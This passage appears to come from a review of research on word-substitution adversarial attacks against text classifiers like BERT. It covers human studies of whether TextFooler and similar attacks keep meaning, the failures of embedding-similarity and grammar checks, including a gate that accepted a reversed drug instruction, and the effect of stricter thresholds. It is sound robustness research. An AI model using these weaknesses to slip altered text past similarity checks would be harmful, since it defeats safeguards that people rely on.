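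TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, on a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". Morris and colleagues had proposed 4 as the minimum for calling a change meaning-preserving. TextFooler scored below that on all three datasets, with 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on the short film reviews and 3.05 on Yelp.

GeneticAttack's lower score is a little surprising, since it requires replacement words to be much closer neighbours of the originals. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefits from its sentence encoder, which GeneticAttack lacks. The attacks also targeted different models, BERT for TextFooler and an LSTM (an older type of neural network) for GeneticAttack, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of their constraints.

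The study is good evidence that TextFooler's output falls short as a whole, but it does not show what percentage of the examples are invalid. An average of 3.28 could come from texts that are nearly all borderline or from a mixture of good and terrible ones. The workers also disagreed a lot. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for a given pair.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with the grammar checker LanguageTool instead of people. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Among TextFooler's examples, the share was 28.3% for the short film reviews, 52.8% for IMDB and 61.2% for Yelp. IMDB and Yelp reviews are much longer, so an attack has more chances to introduce an error. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make. For example, LanguageTool flagged a wrong verb form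 after "to", as in "to knew", twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered texts.

In the last test, workers saw original and TextFooler-altered film reviews in shuffled order, one at a time, and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered.

| | Guessed "real" | Guessed "computer-altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 814 | 186 |
| Altered text | 430 | 570 |

The workers were right in $(814 + 570)/2000 = 69.2\%$ of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker might still be fairly happy with this, since 43% of the guesses about altered texts were "real". But the reviews were short, and the workers had no original to compare them with.

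### From single swaps to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues had people judge one word swap at a time. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of under 80 words, then collected 100 swaps from each attack. Five workers saw each swap highlighted in an 11-word stretch of text and rated the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a swap as preserving meaning if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree".

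| Attack | Average rating (1 to 7) | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than TextFooler |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

For each attack, ten workers also rated a separate set of 100 word pairs without context. The results were similar to those with context for most attacks, but PWWS averaged 3.83 without context and only 2.70 with it, as one would expect from an attack that often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

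The last column of the table is a calculation, since nobody rated the complete altered texts. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. Let $p(i)$ be the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, and $q$ the share of swaps that are valid. Then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i$$

where $N$ is the largest number of changes allowed. With TextFooler's $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is $0.24^2 = 5.8\%$, with three it is $0.24^3 = 1.4\%$, and with five it is 0.08%. Nearly all of the estimated 4% therefore comes from attacks that needed only one or two swaps.

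The 24% figure is uncertain because it is based on 100 swaps. A standard 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%, which would put the three-swap result between 0.4% and 3.3%, so very few attacks would be valid even at the high end.

A bigger problem is that $q^i$ treats the swaps in a text as independent, as if a good first swap made a good second one no more likely. Suppose instead that half the texts are easy to reword, with 48% of swaps valid, and that the other half have no valid swaps at all. The overall share of valid swaps is still 24%. But the share of three-swap attacks that are valid is now

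$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.48^3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0^3 = 5.5\%$$

which is four times the original answer. If validity were all-or-nothing, so that 24% of texts had only valid swaps and the rest had none, the result would be 24% however many words the attack changed.

Valid swaps might also be more common in attacks that change few words, for instance because a small change is enough when the model is easy to fool on a text. This could matter even more. If ten attacks each change one word, all validly, and ten others each change nine words, all invalidly, only 10% of the swaps are valid, but half of the attacks are. The formula would estimate that about 5% of the attacks are valid.

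Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps are not independent, but argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Their first reason is that the last swap is milder than the earlier ones, because every method except PWWS finishes an attack by picking, from the candidates that would succeed, the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Each attack therefore tends to combine a mild swap with harsher ones, which lowers the chance that all of them are valid. If 40% of last swaps and 8% of first swaps were valid, the average would still be 24%, but a two-swap attack would be valid with probability $0.40 \times 0.08 = 3.2\%$ instead of 5.8%.

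Their other reason is that several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. A reader who would accept each of five swaps separately may well say that the sentence with all five no longer means the same. This is plausible, but Hauser and colleagues presented it as an assumption and did not test it.

The dependence could raise or lower the estimate, and the study has no data on which effect is larger. The range of 96% to 99% invalid is therefore much less certain than the ratings it is based on. The ratings alone still count against the attacks. Even for the best of the four, about three quarters of the swaps were rated below "somewhat agree", and a text with many such swaps is no longer a paraphrase of the original.

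### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, surveying 378 adults. They recruited 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey platform. The texts, all 50 words or shorter, came from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals and judged the sentiment, grammar and clarity of each, and whether a computer had altered it. Participants then saw four more altered texts, first alone and then next to their originals.

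Participants gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered texts. They also gave the wrong label to 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks cannot be responsible for the whole 28.14%. The simplest correction is to subtract, which leaves about 17 percentage points. This slightly understates the damage, because with only two labels a reader's mistake on a text whose sentiment has flipped counts as a correct answer. Suppose every altered text has a definite sentiment and people misread it 11.22% of the time, as they do with originals. If $v$ is the share of altered texts that kept their label, then

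$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,v + 0.1122\,(1 - v)$$

which gives $v = 0.78$. On that assumption, about 22% of the altered texts had really changed sentiment. In practice some texts probably became too muddled to have a clear sentiment at all, so this is only a rough figure.

The results also vary widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. In the table, FGA and IGA are later variants of GeneticAttack, and Kuleshov is another synonym attack. The rating of preserved meaning comes from the side-by-side comparison, where 1 means "no" and 4 means "yes".

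| Attack | Correct sentiment | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
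| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the original texts and those altered by the top four attacks in how often people chose the correct sentiment. For BAE and CLARE, people did barely better than chance. A classifier that changes its answer on those texts often gives the same answer as the readers.

BAE and CLARE nevertheless arouse less suspicion than most of the others, probably because their masked language models supply words that fit the sentence.

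Overall, participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts. For TextFooler alone, they suspected 61.5%, close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues found with a different group of people. Participants were worse at identifying which words had changed. They found 45.3% of the altered words when they suspected a text, and 52.4% when they knew how many words to look for. They suspected texts mostly because they were hard to understand. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

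Participants who saw the original and altered texts together said that the attack had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of cases. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts. People may count an odd word as bad grammar even when it breaks no rule, and grammar checkers miss some real errors. Native speakers reported introduced errors more often (45.0%) than people with limited English (31.7%).

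A second grammar result in the study is probably reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, to their surprise, that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%). But the question on the form was whether the text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the grammar was fine. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, people were in fact more suspicious of ungrammatical texts. The rankings of attacks also suggest this mistake. As published, CLARE has the most errors when people see its texts alone and the fewest when they see them next to the originals, while BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern. Reversing the answers about texts shown alone makes the two rankings agree. The 40.6% comes from the side-by-side question, which does not have this problem.

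The mix of texts is also somewhat artificial. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40% for most attacks, so an attack's ordinary output could be rated better or worse than their sample. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which probably helps their ratings for meaning.

### Why TextFooler looks good in one study and terrible in another

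The two figures differ mainly because 85.9% is about labels and 4% is about meaning. In an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, TextFooler changes the review "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". The new version is still clearly positive, but a rater who looks at the change from "had" to "assumed" should reject it because the words have different meanings.

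The same participants who labeled the sentiment of 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly rated its preservation of meaning at 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost". Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that meaning was preserved less well as an attack changed more words, while the share of correct labels did not change measurably. Reviews tend to express their sentiment more than once, so it can remain clear even when many details are lost.

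The gap is wider because the two studies count differently. A reader who labels a whole review can ignore a bad swap and rely on the other words. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as invalid if it contains even one bad swap, so they would reject the sentence about the server even if every other change were perfect.

Even studies that asked people about meaning got different answers. The table converts TextFooler's ratings to a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 1 (the highest). The conversion is crude because it gives "ambiguous", "somehow" and "neutral" the same score, although they mean different things.

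| Study | What people judged | Rating | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, short film reviews | Whether the two texts are similar | 0.91 of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the highlighted changes preserve meaning | 3.28 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves meaning | 2.47 of 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted swap preserves meaning | 3.47 of 7 | 0.41 |

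The developers' own figure stands out from the others, and the dataset doesn't explain why. Morris and colleagues used the same set of short film reviews and got a rating of 3.37 out of 5, or 0.59 on this scale. The victim models and judges differed, but the wording of the question probably matters more. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the few words that differ reverse the meaning. On Mechanical Turk's ready-made form for such tasks, judges rate how similar two texts are, from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

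Similarity is harder to judge in long texts, since few people will compare two long reviews word by word. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) had workers rate pairs of identical texts as a control. They concluded that the length of IMDB reviews makes it harder to tell whether two are identical than with shorter news items. A high similarity score for two long texts is weak evidence that an attack preserved meaning if raters would struggle to recognise an exact copy.

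People who are asked whether a change preserves meaning may judge something else. In Hauser and colleagues' first test run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They had apparently judged whether both words fit the sentence. The researchers then added a warning with that example and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". Studies without such checks may well overstate how much meaning the attacks preserve.

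The choice of task can also affect how often people give altered texts their official label. Hauser and colleagues drew their swaps partly from news, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used only reviews. On AG News, people gave texts altered by CLARE the official label 68.0% of the time, almost as often as the originals. On reviews they did so only 55.4% of the time, against 88.8% for the originals. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label of a review but not the topic of a news item.

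## Why do automatic checks accept invalid examples?

Automatic checks accept invalid examples because most of the replacement words that reach them are bad, and bad replacements often score as high as good ones. The search makes this worse because it tries texts until one fools the victim model and passes the check, so it also finds texts that the check scores wrongly. Much of the evidence comes from Chiang and Lee, who tested each part of a synonym attack separately, mostly on English news items from AG News.

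### Few of the candidates are synonyms

PWWS draws synonyms from all of a word's WordNet senses, so it can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee measured how often it uses a synonym from the wrong sense in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. They used an automatic tool to pick the WordNet sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Of 26,600 swaps, 20.2% were synonyms in that sense, 75.4% were synonyms only in some other sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as another tense. (Their appendix gives slightly different figures for the same number of swaps, with 16.2% matching, 73.2% in the wrong sense and 6.7% in no WordNet category.) The tool sometimes picks the wrong sense, so some of the 75.4% may be fine, but most are probably bad, because Hauser and colleagues' raters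 accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps. Newer attacks still use WordNet in much the same way, including the one in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025).

Attacks that use word vectors or BERT have even fewer synonyms to choose from. Chiang and Lee used three methods to generate 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News. The table gives the average number of each type of candidate.

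| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

On average, about one in 30 candidate replacements is a synonym of the original word in any sense, and the share is lower with BERT. For "Sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the nearest counter-fitted neighbours include "gambling", "toys" and "matches". TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

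The last column overstates the problem because WordNet omits many acceptable replacements. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* that it doesn't list "great" as a synonym of "good". Chiang and Lee argue that a word outside WordNet's synonym list is unlikely to preserve the meaning, but human ratings don't support this very well. When Chiang and Lee sorted TextFooler's actual swaps, only 0.8% were right-sense synonyms and 90.9% fell in the last column. By that standard, TextFooler is far worse than PWWS. Yet Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, nearly twice the share for PWWS. The two studies used different samples, but I wouldn't expect that alone to reverse the order. WordNet is therefore a poor guide to how many of TextFooler's replacements are acceptable, but it is more useful for finding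 clear examples of each type of replacement, which are needed to test the checks.

### Why a stricter word threshold selects inflected forms

A threshold on word similarity works only if good replacements score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this for counter-fitted vectors by mixing right-sense synonyms with one type of bad replacement at a time. At a given threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision as lowering the threshold raises recall from 0 to 1. AUPR is 1 if every right-sense synonym scores above every bad replacement, and about 0.5 if scores are random and the two groups are equally large.

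| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The excellent result for antonyms is expected because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. Wrong-sense synonyms are much harder to remove because each word has only one vector. "Recommend" is therefore equally close to "urge" whichever sense the sentence uses.

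Inflected forms are the worst case because they often score higher than real synonyms. For example, two synonyms might have cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with the original word, while two inflected forms have 0.95 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 would accept both inflected forms and reject both synonyms. Lowering the threshold until it accepts the first synonym would give a precision of 1/3, and lowering it further to accept the second would give 2/4, for an average precision of 0.42.

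This also happens in a real attack. TextFooler-Adj is Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker. Against BERT on AG News, 43.2% of its swaps only changed the form of a word, compared with 5.0% for ordinary TextFooler. The stricter thresholds did some good, raising the share of synonyms with the right sense from 0.8% to 4.3%. But typical results include "Recall Voted" for "Recall Vote" and "world oil marketed" for "world oil market".

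### The other checks miss the same errors

Chiang and Lee next tested the sentence encoder USE. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked. They then replaced one to ten of the words TextFooler had changed, using a single type of replacement each time, and compared 15-word windows, as TextFooler does.

Antonyms had about as high a cosine similarity as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about as high as synonyms for the right sense. Inflected forms scored highest. Even random common words averaged above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of replacement overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good replacements from bad. Comparing whole texts instead of windows made the scores even higher.

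The small BERT encoder that A2T uses separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, but it could not reliably distinguish synonyms that fit a word's sense in context from synonyms of its other senses. The best-rated model in a popular library of sentence encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2, was also a poor filter.

That leaves the grammar checker to catch the inflected forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs by rules meant to make every sentence ungrammatical, such as turning past-tense verbs into "-ing" forms. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool flagged an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It found nothing wrong with a text that included "IBM to hires even more new workers". LanguageTool might catch more errors in ordinary prose, since news items often run a headline into the first sentence, but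 attacks on AG News alter this same kind of text.

The checks therefore accept some of the same invalid examples. "Marketed" has a vector close to that of "market", replacing one with the other barely changes the sentence vector, and LanguageTool doesn't flag it. The part-of-speech check also allows the replacement, because TextFooler-Adj lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Adding another check removes few bad examples if it accepts the same ones as the existing checks.

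### The search finds the check's mistakes

A check that is fairly accurate on ordinary sentence pairs can still accept many invalid examples during an attack. Suppose an attack can produce 1,000 altered versions of a text, of which 200 are valid, and the check accepts 90% of the valid versions and 20% of the invalid ones. It then accepts 180 valid and 160 invalid versions, so 47% of the accepted versions are invalid.

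The attack keeps only texts that change the victim model's answer. Suppose the model errs on 2% of the valid texts and changes its answer on 20% of the invalid ones, often because the correct answer has changed. The expected number of successes is then

$$180 \times 0.02 = 3.6 \text{ valid} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 160 \times 0.20 = 32 \text{ invalid}$$

so 90% of the successes are invalid. This share rises as the model improves. If the model classified every valid version correctly, the 32 invalid successes would remain, and the attack would still report a success rate above zero.

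The attack also needs only one success per input. If one candidate in 1,000 is invalid, passes the check and changes the model's answer, an attack that tries 1,000 independent candidates finds at least one such text with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$$

An attack may test many candidates for each input, so even a small error rate per comparison can produce an invalid "success" on most inputs. Real candidates for the same text are not independent, so a calculation that assumes independence won't give the exact rate, but a longer search still has more chances to find an invalid example that the check accepts.

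Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gave this problem its name. An attack that uses a similarity model $S$ with threshold $\epsilon$ counts an altered text as a success if

$$F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x_{adv}) \geq \epsilon$$

If the changed text really keeps the original meaning, the victim model $F$ has made the mistake, and Morris calls the text a first-order adversarial example. A second-order adversarial example is a text that fools the similarity model $S$, whatever $F$ predicts. In one example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the attack changes the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The victim model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. But USE scores the two hypotheses as similar, so an ordinary attack would wrongly count this as an error by the victim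 model.

### Measuring how easily a check is fooled

Morris measures this weakness by running two attacks at each similarity threshold. The ordinary attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier, using $S$ as the check. The other tries to fool $S$ itself by replacing at least three words with antonyms, and it succeeds if the similarity stays above the threshold. Both use GPT-2 to reject words that are unlikely in context.

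The constraint robustness curve plots the first attack's success rate against the second's as the threshold changes. A good check lets through many synonym examples before it lets through many antonym examples, so the area under its curve is large. Morris divides this area by the highest success rate of each attack, which gives a score from 0 to 1 called ACCS (Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic). With an area of 0.105 and highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance,

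$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{0.105}{0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.5$$

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token, on three datasets with three victim models each. USE scored between 0.383 and 0.730, and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. USE scored higher in all nine comparisons, although the closest was 0.383 to 0.382. Both scored highest on SNLI and much lower on the two sets of film reviews. Morris concludes that USE is effective as a constraint and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but acknowledges that neither scored especially high.

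This verdict is hard to reconcile with Chiang and Lee's, and I think theirs is more accurate for actual attacks. Morris's experiment shows that USE is better than BERTScore at rejecting texts with several antonyms, but not that it is good at recognising preserved meaning, because nobody checked the examples he counts as first-order. Those examples come from WordNet swaps restricted by GPT-2, and Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's WordNet swaps use the wrong sense of the word. Many of his first-order examples could therefore be second-order.

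Requiring three antonyms also makes the test easier for the encoder, since similarity tends to fall with each replacement, while a real attack can succeed with one bad word. Antonyms are a rare error. In Chiang and Lee's test, none of the 30 candidates from counter-fitted neighbours were antonyms, and WordNet lists only 0.34% of BAE's swaps against BERT as antonyms. A related word that doesn't fit is a much more common problem, and Morris did not test for it.

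He also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, and inferred that most published examples may be real errors by the victim model. But the difference could arise because sentences with three replaceable antonyms are less common than sentences with a replaceable synonym. In support, he cites a human study in which people supposedly judged the meaning preserved "around 65% of the time", but that figure is probably TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5 written as a percentage, not a share of valid examples.

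### Do newer embedding models fix this?

Newer embedding models handle antonyms and negation better, but they still make too many mistakes to be the only check. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to training on context, which also causes it in ordinary word vectors. Further training can reduce the weakness.

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues tested 60 sentence encoders on 6,000 sentence pairs that differ by a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word or a negation. They chose the synonyms by hand to fit the context, which avoids synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Encoders trained mainly on paraphrases and entailment were very sensitive to negation and antonyms. Encoders trained on questions and answers were not, probably because a negated answer still answers the question. Most encoders trained on a mixture of 1.17 billion pairs, of which only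 0.24% were entailment data, scored a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a version with a synonym swapped in. More training data of the wrong kind can therefore make an encoder worse for checking attacks.

Later tests found similar errors in stronger models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, asked eight general-purpose models to pick a sentence's near-paraphrase over its negation. They were right 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and offered three choices, three embedding models built on large language models scored 55%, 59% and 82%. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 models and found that a sentence with an antonym scored at least as high as a paraphrase in 31% of cases, and a negated sentence did so in 29%.

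These error rates probably overstate the problem for word-substitution attacks, because a paraphrase often changes most of the words while a negation changes only one or two. In Frias's (2026) *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an instruction and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while an instruction and a faithful rewrite shared about 6%. One deployed check, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, accepted all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" with a cosine of 0.9608.

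When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because the test had only ten pairs of each kind per task. This comparison is more relevant to synonym attacks because their outputs always share most of their words with the original. The *Sentence Smith* results are also consistent with word overlap affecting scores. Many models scored above 0.90 on paraphrases with high overlap, but the best scored just over 0.80 on more varied ones.

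Choosing a threshold is also difficult. Frias tried five thresholds from working software and published recommendations, and no encoder averaged more than 70% accuracy across valid and invalid pairs at any of them. The best threshold depended strongly on word overlap. Someone designing a word-substitution attack could tune the threshold for high overlap only, which should help, but would still have to balance rejecting good rewordings against accepting bad ones.

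Larger models are not reliably better either. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested whether models placed a translated sentence closer to its English original than to an English version with one change of meaning. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent model, was right 80% of the time on average, while LaBSE, an older model with roughly a tenth as many parameters, was right 88% of the time. These averages cover hundreds of languages, many with little training data, so they may understate performance on English. But in one of the datasets, accuracy was also 16% lower for paragraphs than for sentences, with only one sentence changed in each altered paragraph. Attacks that compare whole reviews face the same difficulty of detecting a small change in a longer text.

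Cosine similarity itself is part of the problem. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect antonyms from a language model's internal activations, almost perfectly for Meta's Llama, even though cosine similarity was a poor guide. Cao got a related result by giving more weight to the parts of each vector that distinguish paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the eight general-purpose models' average on the harder test from 59% to 74%. Neither study tested its method against an attack, which would probably lower the accuracy by searching for the remaining errors.

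## How far does attack success fall when the checks are tightened?

TextFooler's success rate against BERT falls from 85–95% to 5–15% when its thresholds are high enough for people to agree, on average, that the meaning survives. Morris and colleagues found this by keeping TextFooler's search and changing its constraints. They named the new attack TFAdjusted, and Chiang and Lee tested it as TextFooler-Adj. Part of the fall comes from removing invalid examples, and part from leaving the attack very few rewordings to try.

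### Setting the thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues first set the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. They showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They then grouped the pairs by the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted vectors, in steps of 0.02, and chose 0.9 as the minimum. TextFooler's minimum is 0.5, so the largest angle allowed between two word vectors fell from 60 degrees to 26.

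With the word threshold fixed, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. They chose 0.98, where the workers on average agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The sentence vectors came from a version of BERT trained to rate similarity, so 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878, which applies to USE. The choice of 0.98 also depends on the word threshold, since a looser word threshold with an even stricter sentence threshold might have earned the same ratings.

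TFAdjusted also runs LanguageTool during the search and rejects any candidate that adds a grammatical error.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |

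The ratings improved a lot, although Yelp still falls just short of the 4 that Morris and colleagues set as their standard. Altered film reviews also became harder to spot. Workers correctly labelled reviews as real or altered 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% with TextFooler. Morris and colleagues report new grammatical errors in 0% of TFAdjusted's examples, but this result is guaranteed because the attack discards every text in which LanguageTool finds one.

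"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" also prints ten randomly chosen attempts on the short reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. Most of the successes lost under TFAdjusted had changed the review's meaning. For example, TextFooler had changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one, and "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". TFAdjusted's one success changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", and BERT was only 61% confident in the correct label before the attack.

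*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) independently reran TFAdjusted with several measures of sentence similarity and also found low success rates, none above 12%. With USE, the rate was below 3% on every dataset, which left fewer than 25 usable sentences per 1,000 attacked. The paper's own encoder gave a higher success rate, by more than five percentage points on average, after a correction for examples that human annotators rejected. The measured success rate therefore depends on the encoder as well as the model under attack.

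### Which check does the work

Morris and colleagues removed one check at a time and ran the attack again.

| Check removed | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Grammar | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

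(The MNLI rate with every check in place is 14.3% here and 14.8% in the main results.)

Removing the word check restored more than half of the lost attack success on every dataset. On IMDB, the success rate rose slightly above TextFooler's 85.0%, probably because TextFooler requires a word similarity of at least 0.5, while the attack without the word check had no minimum.

Hauser and colleagues got a similar result with other attacks. They added TextFooler's lenient threshold, a word cosine of at least 0.5, to three attacks that normally have no such rule. On AG News, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack, and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE. Few of the replacements that WordNet or BERT supplies are close to the original word among the counter-fitted vectors. BAE's rate is near zero because almost no candidate passes all of its checks, so we can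 learn very little about the victim model from it.

The grammar check made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. Replacements that pass the word and sentence checks may rarely break the grammar, or they may break it in ways that LanguageTool misses. The second explanation is at least partly right, since LanguageTool missed most of the verb errors in Chiang and Lee's test. A better grammar checker could therefore lower the success rate further.

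The ablation also counts every success, whether or not the example is valid. The word check blocks the most successes, but Morris and colleagues give no human ratings for the ablated attacks, so the table does not show which check best separates valid examples from invalid ones.

### Lower thresholds, compared with the original text

Hauser and colleagues argue that the proposed thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. For the 400 swaps that people had rated in context, they plotted how often raters accepted a swap against its word similarity and USE score. Acceptance rose with both scores, but raters also accepted some swaps well below the thresholds, which an attack using those thresholds would reject.

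They therefore tried more moderate settings. They also changed the sentence check to compare each new text with the original instead of the previous version, which prevents the drift that TextFooler allows.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the previous version (TextFooler) | 85.0% | 90.5% |
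| 0.5 | 0.878, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Attack success falls most when TextFooler's sentence check compares the altered text with the original, with both thresholds unchanged. The check as published blocks hardly anything, but comparing against the original at the same cut-off lowers success by 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. This complicates the conclusion that the word check accounts for most of the fall, because a sentence check that uses the original text can block many attacks even with a lenient word threshold. If TFAdjusted kept TextFooler's way of comparing texts, the ablation understates how much a sentence check can reduce attack success.

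The objection to the word threshold is sound because Morris and colleagues set it where the average rating was high enough, which excludes some individual pairs that people would accept. The objection to the sentence threshold is harder to judge because Hauser and colleagues plotted USE scores, while 0.98 applies to a different encoder. Their looser settings also risk allowing swaps that people would reject. Raters accepted only 24% of the swaps that TextFooler made with a minimum similarity of 0.5, and Hauser and colleagues did not collect new ratings for the texts that their adjusted attacks produced.

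Their results still strengthen the main finding, because success drops to around 10% well before the thresholds reach 0.9 and 0.98. Yoo and colleagues found a partial exception. They also required a word cosine of 0.9, but combined it with a BERTScore of at least 0.9 and used no grammar checker. Under these checks, TextFooler's search still succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews, compared with 5.3% for TFAdjusted. A BERTScore of 0.9 is easy to reach when only a few words in a long review have changed.

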